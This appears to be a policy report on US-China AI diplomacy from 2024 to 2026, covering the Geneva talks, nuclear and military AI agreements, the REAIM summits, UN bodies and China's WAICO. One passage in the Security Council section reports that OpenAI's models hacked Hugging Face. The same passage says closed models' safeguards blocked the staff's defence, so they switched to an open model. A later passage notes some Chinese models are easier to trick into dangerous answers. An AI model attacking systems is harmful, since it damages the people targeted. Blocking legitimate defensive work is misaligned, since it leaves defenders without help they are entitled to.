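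A second round seemed likely for a while. Sullivan met Wang near Beijing on August 27 and 28, 2024, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) says they agreed to hold another round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "progress and next steps" on AI safety and risk. On this occasion the Chinese government publicly committed itself to more than the American government did.

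The round never took place. Biden left office in January 2025, and in September 2026 the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that two years had passed since the governments' last dialogue on AI safety. The two governments did continue to discuss AI in another form. In Lima in November 2024, after more than a year of negotiation, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

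### Why there was no second round under Biden

Many Americans who have written about the Geneva talks say the two delegations came to discuss different things. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper did not name the four, and its account gives mostly the American view. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the same mismatch, and the announcements made before the meeting support it.

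Experts outside government had similar differences. In discussions that Geopolitechs describes first-hand, American experts wanted to know whether China took the most extreme dangers seriously, while most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI. Some of the Chinese experts also thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to label AI output and have their models assessed, whereas Congress had passed no comparable law.

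Chinese officials may have understood the extreme risks better than they showed. Six months earlier, China had signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned about problems of control. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted China's professed lack of interest in the most advanced AI, noting that Chinese technologists follow American work closely. Sullivan was more inclined to believe the Chinese officials. He thought they found talk of losing control "a bit abstract" and less relevant to the way they expected to use AI.

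The two governments' different agendas explain why the meeting achieved little, but they explain less well why there was no second round. Both governments knew about their differences by August, when China said it had agreed to meet again.

There is strong evidence that chip controls soured the talks. China complained about them in its readout, and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Singer says the idea of easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments failed in 2024, and thinks it should fail again.

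There is much less evidence that US chip controls ended the talks. Xi agreed to the talks a month after the United States tightened those controls. In August, Wang demanded an end to American "suppression" of Chinese technology, but by China's account he also agreed to a second round of talks at the same meeting. When China cuts off contact to punish the United States, it usually makes that clear. Kimmel recalls that it suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. China made no comparable announcement about the AI talks.

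Rush Doshi, who negotiated with China for the Biden administration, said that Beijing limited what the talks could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. His criticism is only partly fair, because the Chinese delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries and the cyberspace regulator. The foreign ministry led the delegation, however, and the published lists of participants do not show how much the other officials knew about advanced models or how much they spoke.

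Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that the channel did not survive the change of president mainly because diplomats and White House generalists ran it, rather than institutions on either side with technical skill and authority over frontier models. Singer, by contrast, says that the Americans brought technical experts. The two accounts may be compatible, since policy officials can lead a delegation that includes specialists. China later seemed to accept part of the criticism. Before the 2026 talks, it wanted technical rather than political discussions and planned to spend a month deciding which ministries should attend, according to Quartz (2026).

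Better-qualified officials might have had a more useful conversation in Geneva and built working relationships that a new president would have found worth keeping. But they could not have made him want the talks.

The American election is the best-supported explanation for the long gap after January 2025. A week after the Geneva meeting, an analysis from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". He has an interest in defending his own diplomacy, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also describes the new administration as lukewarm and more concerned with chips and computing power.

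The two sides did not meet again during Biden's last eight months in office, which Trump's lack of interest cannot explain. China's vague phrase "appropriate time" fits Sullivan's impression that Xi's government was in no hurry. Chinese officials may also have preferred to wait for the result of the November presidential election, though none is known to have said so.

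## Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to the American side, Trump and Xi extended the idea to any major military action. Neither agreement defined human control, and both governments have refused to support similar language proposed by other countries.

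### Why AI in nuclear command is dangerous

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. In that time officers have to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and contact a national leader, who may have only a few minutes to choose a response.

Warning systems have raised false alarms. In November 1979, a training program running by mistake on American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

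AI might catch such errors sooner by comparing data from many sensors at once. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the software largely on simulations, and it could fail on an event the simulations left out. An enemy could also feed it false signals. People tend to trust a machine that has usually been right, so an officer in Petrov's position might hesitate to overrule one that reported an attack with 98% confidence.

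AI could give leaders more time to think by speeding up analysis, but it could also leave them less time if it helps each side find the other's mobile launchers and submarines. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has reason to fire early or to arrange its retaliation in advance. The Soviet Union arranged for retaliation in the 1980s with Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on the launch order if its leaders were dead.

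China long avoided some of this pressure by keeping most of its warheads apart from their missiles and planning to strike back only after an attack had landed. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, China is now building the satellites and radars it would need to launch its missiles before the first incoming warhead arrives. It would then depend far more on the software that interprets signals from those satellites and radars.

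### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, eleven days after Trump's election. According to the White House readout, both saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. China had never said this before, according to the United States Institute of Peace.

The agreement took more than a year to reach. When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan answered that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" and left reporters to draw their own conclusions, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). His longer-term worry was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything in those spaces", though he did not think anyone was about to give a computer control of nuclear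 weapons. He presented the statement as a basic principle on which the two countries could build.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not mention early warning or decision-support software, which advises commanders. An AI system could interpret radar signals, estimate how many minutes were left and recommend a target, and a president who then approved the strike would have complied with the statement. The two leaders also did not address cyberattacks on command networks, or conventional missiles that an enemy might mistake for nuclear ones. They set no rules for checking compliance.

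In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had already used broader wording, jointly promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The document adopted at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 used nearly the same words, and China did not endorse it. China's main objection was to the nuclear passage, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Two months later, in Lima, China accepted a sentence without the word "informing".

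China may have wanted to remain free to use AI in the warning system it is building. It may equally have been willing to make a promise to the United States but not to let a conference of mostly non-nuclear states write rules for its arsenal. When a reporter asked about China's refusal in Seoul, Sullivan said he could not speak for China's decision-making.

In Lima the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase that closely follows China's 2023 Initiative. Each side therefore got a sentence close to its earlier position.

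Neither leader gave up much by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because presidents already have strong reasons to keep the power to start a nuclear war for themselves. The promise is therefore weak evidence of willingness to cooperate, but it is fairly believable without inspections, at least in peacetime. The incentive to keep that power could change in a war if a leader came to expect a strike on the capital.

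The leaders also affirmed in Lima that their armed forces should keep talking. Within days, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, the first breakdown in military talks for a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It did not withdraw the nuclear statement, but that statement required no meetings that China could have cancelled.

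Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he had no assurance Trump would uphold the agreement. A year later, Mexico put a resolution before the United Nations on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It asked disarmament bodies to take up the problem urgently. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, and attributes this to their not wanting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. China and the United States did not break their promise by withholding support, but neither would help open the principle to discussion with other countries.

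### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States both signed the first summit's "call to action", nine months before they signed the Bletchley declaration. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports more than 60 signatory countries. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives the number as 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

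The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points and no legal force. It describes an effort to put military AI higher on the political agenda. Courthouse News reported that the signatories wanted humans to "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when armies use AI. An army can satisfy that phrase by naming an officer who will answer for a strike afterwards, even if nobody approved it beforehand. At the REAIM meeting, China's delegate warned against seeking absolute military advantage through AI and recommended that such work take place at the UN.

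At the same summit, the Biden administration presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November 2023, 45 countries had joined, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not China, according to the South China Morning Post. The members held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. That work stopped when the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security.

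| Text | Date | Endorsed by | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| American-led Political Declaration | November 2023 | 45 countries | No | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 countries | No | Yes |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 countries | No | No |

The United States had also lost interest by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, and neither it nor China endorsed the summit's text. A month earlier, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had published an AI strategy in which it sought to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and accepted "any lawful use" of the technology.

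The text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories. According to RSIS, an expert commission set up by the Dutch government had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the text omits it.

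The list includes Britain, France and Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons, and 22 of the EU's 27 members, all except Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Several delegates told Waldersee (2026), who covered the meeting for Reuters, that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. That could explain why the Baltic states and Poland, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, did not sign, though none of them has publicly given that reason.

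China's refusals began while the United States was still leading the effort, so American disengagement cannot explain them. But when the United States withdrew, China did not take its place. After A Coruña, the only major text on military AI from these summits that both countries had supported was the first and loosest one.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

An autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so in a formal group of experts. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Its mandate runs until the end of 2026.

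China has said since 2018 that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in a 2022 working paper it defined the "unacceptable" ones so narrowly that few armies would want them. To qualify, a weapon must act without human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to develop beyond its makers' expectations. A drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would fall outside the definition.

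American policy is more permissive as written, but perhaps not very different in practice. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The United States has long preferred voluntary rules to a treaty.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to adopt its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria had introduced. The United States and the EU's members voted for it, and Russia and India voted against. China abstained, even though the resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. Two later resolutions were also modest. Their results included two days of consultations in New York.

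In October 2025, the United States voted against a resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to Just Security. The resolution only arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva.

If the expert group cannot agree to negotiate a treaty, the treaty's supporters will probably turn to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They could write a treaty there without China or the United States, but it would not bind those two countries, whose militaries have the most advanced AI.

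### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a CNBC interview on November 20, 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent gave differing descriptions of what the two presidents had agreed about military AI, AsiaOne reported. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

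These promises differ greatly in scope. A promise about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing between two trucks, or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile. A president or a senior general orders a "major military operation" anyway, so a promise limited to those would let both armies keep building weapons that select their own targets, as long as a person had ordered the campaign.

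The Chinese account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is his standard line from 2023, and it does not mention armies. In the same readout, Trump calls for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

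Neither government is known to have published a text of the agreement. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent did not necessarily invent the agreement. Xi may well have accepted the point in conversation, since it resembles what he says in public and readouts leave out much of what leaders discuss. But China has made no visible commitment on military operations, and a Chinese official could later deny any such commitment without contradicting Xinhua.

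The Lima agreement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen agreement may cover much more, but the evidence for that comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description in a television interview. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, but this will be hard to check until the two sides put its terms in writing.

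### What human involvement would require

An officer overseeing an attack might approve each shot, which soldiers call having a human "in the loop", or watch a system that fires by itself and stop it if necessary, which they call having a human "on the loop". The officer might also set an area, a time and a type of target and then let the weapon search. All three could count as human involvement, although in the last case perhaps nobody will know exactly what the weapon will hit.

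Requiring human approval for every shot would make some weapons less effective. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor could not react in time. Drones that depend on an operator stop working when an enemy jams the radio link, which gives armies a strong reason to let them finish an attack without one. A useful agreement would have to specify whether these weapons were exempt, because otherwise each side would probably exempt its own.

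A person can also approve decisions without exercising real judgment. If software proposes a hundred targets an hour and one officer has to accept or reject them, the officer has 36 seconds for each and may have no information except what the software supplies. For the officer's judgment to matter, they need enough time, some independent evidence and the authority to refuse without being punished for it. In a nuclear alert, the independent evidence might come from a second kind of sensor, such as radar to check a satellite's warning. Occasionally testing officers with false recommendations would also help, by showing whether they catch them.

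Outsiders can observe very little of how an army keeps humans in control of its weapons. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but whether a drone needs permission to fire may depend on a setting in its software. An army could show inspectors the setting that requires permission and change it the next day. Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence, but the army could alter them, and they would also reveal how it fights. Few governments would let a rival examine the software of a weapon or a nuclear warning system, because the rival might find a way to disable it.

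Published doctrine, training manuals, purchases and military exercises can provide indirect evidence of how much an army relies on automation. The United States publishes more of this information than China does. During a war, weapons that kept finding new targets after losing their radio links would be a strong sign that no one was approving each attack, but this evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

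### The memorandum on military crises

If a machine attacked something by mistake, its military would first need to contact the other side and explain. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that China's one-page statement gave few details. The militaries have not published a draft, and the announcements do not say that the memorandum will cover AI.

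U.S. and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3, led by Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). On November 13, in reply to a reporter's question about military contacts, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry said the two sides had discussed how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Neither account mentions the memorandum.

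If "as soon as possible" meant before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the document was behind schedule by mid-November. Negotiators were trying to finish it in time for that meeting, but divisions inside the American administration had slowed them down, according to a summary of a South China Morning Post report in the Russian magazine *Profile*. If that is right, the delay came more from Washington than from Beijing. No English-language report of a signing had appeared by December 5. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

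Older arrangements have continued in the meantime. Chinese and American officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to review how well their ships and aircraft had followed existing rules for safe encounters, and exchanged ideas for next year's meeting, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The talks went ahead the same week the United States tightened its chip restrictions, which suggests that, for now, China is not withholding military contact in response to American technology policy.

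Contact in a crisis is harder to maintain. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, although the two countries already had a military hotline. A new memorandum would therefore be most useful if it committed each side to answer within a set time, even when the other side was to blame.

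## The United Nations and China's new AI organisation

The United States and China agreed much more easily on civilian AI at the UN General Assembly, where each led a resolution on the subject in 2024 and co-sponsored the other's. By September 2026 the Trump administration opposed almost any UN role in governing AI. China still supported a UN role, but it had also founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

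### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the first resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the General Assembly adopted it on March 21, 2024. Governments agreed that people's rights need the same protection online as offline, including when AI is involved. They encouraged developers to test systems for risks before releasing them and to help users recognise AI-generated content. They also called on countries to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Much of the text is about helping developing countries share in the technology, which made the resolution easier for them to support.

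China led the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on July 1. It dealt with capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to obtain and use AI. The Assembly encouraged richer countries to share knowledge, train people and support digital infrastructure, and called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. This repeated a complaint China had made about American technology restrictions in its 2023 Initiative, but in terms mild enough for the United States to accept.

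The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. China was among more than 120 co-sponsors of the American text, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors of the Chinese one. The White House mentioned this mutual support in its summary of the Lima meeting that November. American diplomats said they had worked to keep references to human rights and trustworthy AI in the Chinese draft.

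The United States backed China's resolution only seven weeks after the Geneva talks had ended with each government complaining about the other. Neither government had to give up much, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and these two contained no deadlines or sums of money. China followed up on its resolution in December 2024, when it and Zambia started a group of countries at the UN to promote capacity-building.

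### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 world leaders agreed that the UN would create a scientific panel on AI and hold a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled how both would work in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and speak for themselves rather than for their governments. No more than two may come from any one country. Each year they write a report summarising existing research on AI's capabilities, risks and effects on society. The Assembly specified that the reports should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may not tell governments what to do about the risks they describe. The panel has no power to test a model or demand information from a company.

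Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can all take part in the Dialogue, where the scientists present their report. The Dialogue was to meet first in Geneva and then in New York. The chairs write a summary of the discussion, which nobody has to accept. Neither body's remit covers military AI.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China and most of America's allies voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat told the Assembly that the panel went far beyond the UN's authority or competence. Two Americans and two Chinese nevertheless sit on it.

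The American objection is hard to reconcile with the panel's powers, since its members can only publish reports. A more reasonable worry would be that a UN body's descriptions of risk later become the basis for rules, as happened with climate science. China's vote in favour is weak evidence that it is willing to cooperate, because the panel cannot ask the Chinese government or Chinese companies to do anything. Supporting the panel also let China side with most of the world while the United States was almost alone in objecting.

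Governments held the first Dialogue in July 2026, alongside a UN technology summit. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates the world's postal services, proposed a voluntary, risk-based framework there for using AI in the post. Participants in the Dialogue can make such proposals but cannot turn them into binding rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote a month later that little of substance was happening on AI regulation at the UN and that nobody there was discussing a treaty. This assessment is harsh on two bodies in their first year, but accurate about their limited powers.

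### The Security Council and the "globalist scheme"

The UN Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can pass resolutions that bind every country. It met to discuss AI on September 23, 2026, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the council for shared international rules.

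Amodei, of Anthropic, proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check whether the others were keeping their promises, and then a worldwide alert system. Altman, of OpenAI, called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

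Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. His staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. His account complicates the case against open-weight models, because the lack of restrictions that helps attackers also helped his staff defend the company.

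Pakistan's foreign minister said keeping human judgment and control over AI was the top priority. Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a reference to American chip controls. China had made both points in its Initiative three years earlier.

Trump had already told the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, a few hours before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

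Trump was wrong about China's position on international institutions. China had voted for the UN panel and had launched a new AI organisation two months earlier. He was closer to the truth about restraints on AI companies, since China has not proposed an international rule that would make its own developers delay or withhold a model. At the White House, Xi repeated his usual statement about human control. Roytburg noted that it closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before.

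The administration was open to some agreements about AI. That same week, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. His proposal resembles part of what Amodei wanted, but it would operate between the two governments instead of through the UN. While the United States prefers this approach to working through the UN, the Security Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules on AI, because the United States, like China, can veto them.

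### From proposal to treaty in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the new organisation on July 26, 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government planned from the start to put the headquarters there, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported.

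On the same day, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, a list of 13 areas for cooperation. Most concern development, including digital infrastructure, data, open-source software, energy use and help for poorer countries. In the safety section, China called for common ways of testing AI for risks, and for governments to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. This was more practical than the 2023 Initiative, but China still did not say who should do any of it or when.

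Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI plan, which aimed to export American AI to friendly countries and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. So both governments were competing for partners that summer.

Representatives of 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said "a handful of countries" could not govern AI and every nation needed a seat at the table. In these remarks he welcomed the organisation but did not endorse Chinese leadership of it.

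The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, calls WAICO part of a push to shape the rules for technology outside the UN system. Both descriptions are accurate. WAICO's members promise to support the UN's work on AI but do not answer to the General Assembly.

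Beijing Daily reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, making China the first country to ratify it. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily noted that this had taken less than four months, and said that AI governance was fragmented and gave developing countries far too little say. A critic could answer that another organisation makes the fragmentation worse.

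The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, so after China's decision it still needed two more. On November 9, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed the ratification and said, according to Xinhua, that China would keep working to get the organisation up and running. WAICO is still one of China's clearer successes at turning words into action, because the government went from a speech to a signed treaty in about a year, although it was promising something it wanted anyway.

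### Who joined

Eight more countries signed within weeks of the ceremony. Seven of them signed on July 31, according to 全球人工智能创新治理中心 (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The table follows the list of 37 members in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which places Russia in Asia. By November the Chinese government was referring to 38 founding members.

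| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
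| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and more than a third of those people live in China.

Many large developing countries are missing from the list, including Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Bangladesh, Saudi Arabia and India, which hosted the AI summit in February 2026. According to Magliveras, more than a hundred countries sent representatives to the Shanghai conference, so most of those that attended did not sign. Some may need more time, while others, especially India, have reasons not to join a body that China founded and hosts.

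### What the organisation can do

Magliveras goes through the founding agreement article by article. The members want to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with the technology and those without it, and deal with its risks together. They limit the organisation to civilian AI.

The members' first listed function is to build a platform that matches supply and demand, so that a country needing, say, software for crop forecasts can find a provider. They also plan to cooperate on training, research and open-source software. They want to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and to bring these closer to the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of communications authorities in the former Soviet countries, lists common technical standards as the first function. SESEC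 lists help for developing countries as the first priority.

WAICO has a Council, in which every member sits, and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of the members are present. Members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision. (Magliveras calculates 13 votes for the original 29 members, but two-thirds of the 20 who would have to attend is 14.) The rules he describes give China no veto.

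China could still have great influence at first. A country that has signed but not ratified is not yet a full member, so the first Council might consist of China and two others. Magliveras warns that one member could then take decisions alone. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, but his broader concern is sound. The countries that ratify early will be able to use the Council to set the rules of procedure, the financial rules and each member's contribution before the rest join.

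WAICO has no power to inspect laboratories, test models without their developers' consent or punish countries that ignore its standards. A legal scholar writing for Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, had used China's 2025 proposal to argue for a much stronger organisation than the one China and its partners created. It would have monitored compliance with common safety standards, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Magliveras wonders whether WAICO might one day produce binding rules that the UN could not ignore, but the functions he lists are limited to coordination and sharing, and members would probably have to agree to new powers first.

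### Money and safety work

Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale that follows the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of countries and another for the least developed. The agreement gives no amounts. WAICO may also earn money from its projects and accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Any gifts from Chinese AI companies could matter because the organisation's platform could also bring those companies customers.

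The most definite offer of help so far came from China. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, China Economic Review reported. If only the other 37 members shared them, each would get about 27 places a year. The courses could make a real difference to a small ministry that has nobody who can judge an AI contract, but not to a country's ability to build the technology.

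WAICO is not known to have started any safety work. Countries at the Shanghai conference issued two documents alongside the treaty, an action plan on cooperation and development and another on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Neither is a WAICO programme. None of the three work priorities SESEC describes is about preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control.

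WAICO could do useful safety work. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, noted studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier than Western ones to trick into dangerous answers. Many of WAICO's members are likely to use those models. She thought the organisation could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing of these models. Chinese developers would have a reason to listen, because WAICO's members are their customers.

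### Help for developing countries or a Chinese bloc

China presents WAICO as an answer to the needs of developing countries, and those needs are real. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, had no part in any of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. WAICO is open to all states without political conditions, and its founding agreement deals mostly with access, training and cooperation.

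It also offers some countries a second supplier. Blablová thought China could look like the steadier partner because American policies were confusing and changed quickly, including short-lived licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's models. A government that fears losing access to an American model has a good reason to stay on good terms with China, whatever it thinks of Chinese politics.

Most of this help does not need a new organisation, which weakens China's account. On the evidence so far, Blablová saw WAICO mainly as a way to group together work that China was already doing with individual countries. The UN could also have run a training programme based on the Chinese-led resolution of 2024. Setting up a separate body gave China a headquarters in Shanghai and a role in writing the rules.

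Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, told CEIAS that WAICO is one of several institutions China is building in parallel to existing ones. He thinks it can succeed without replacing the UN or Western groups. If it trains officials and sets standards, Chinese ideas about state control of information may come to seem normal, and members may promote them elsewhere. He was particularly worried that Serbia, a European country, had joined. But he called China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

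China also has a commercial interest in the organisation. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told CEIAS that China wants its open-weight models to become the world's default. China is by far the strongest AI developer among the members, so a platform that matches supply with demand will probably match many countries with Chinese companies. Standards could then spread along with the software, as Blablová suggested, without a formal agreement. But García Herrero thought that giving models away would leave Chinese companies with little profit.

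WAICO's membership only partly fits the idea of a bloc. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela have been at odds with the United States for years, but Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa deal with both sides. Kenya helped found the network of AI safety institutes, which China has never joined. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. These governments have not chosen China over the West by joining WAICO, and they would lose something if it forced them to choose.

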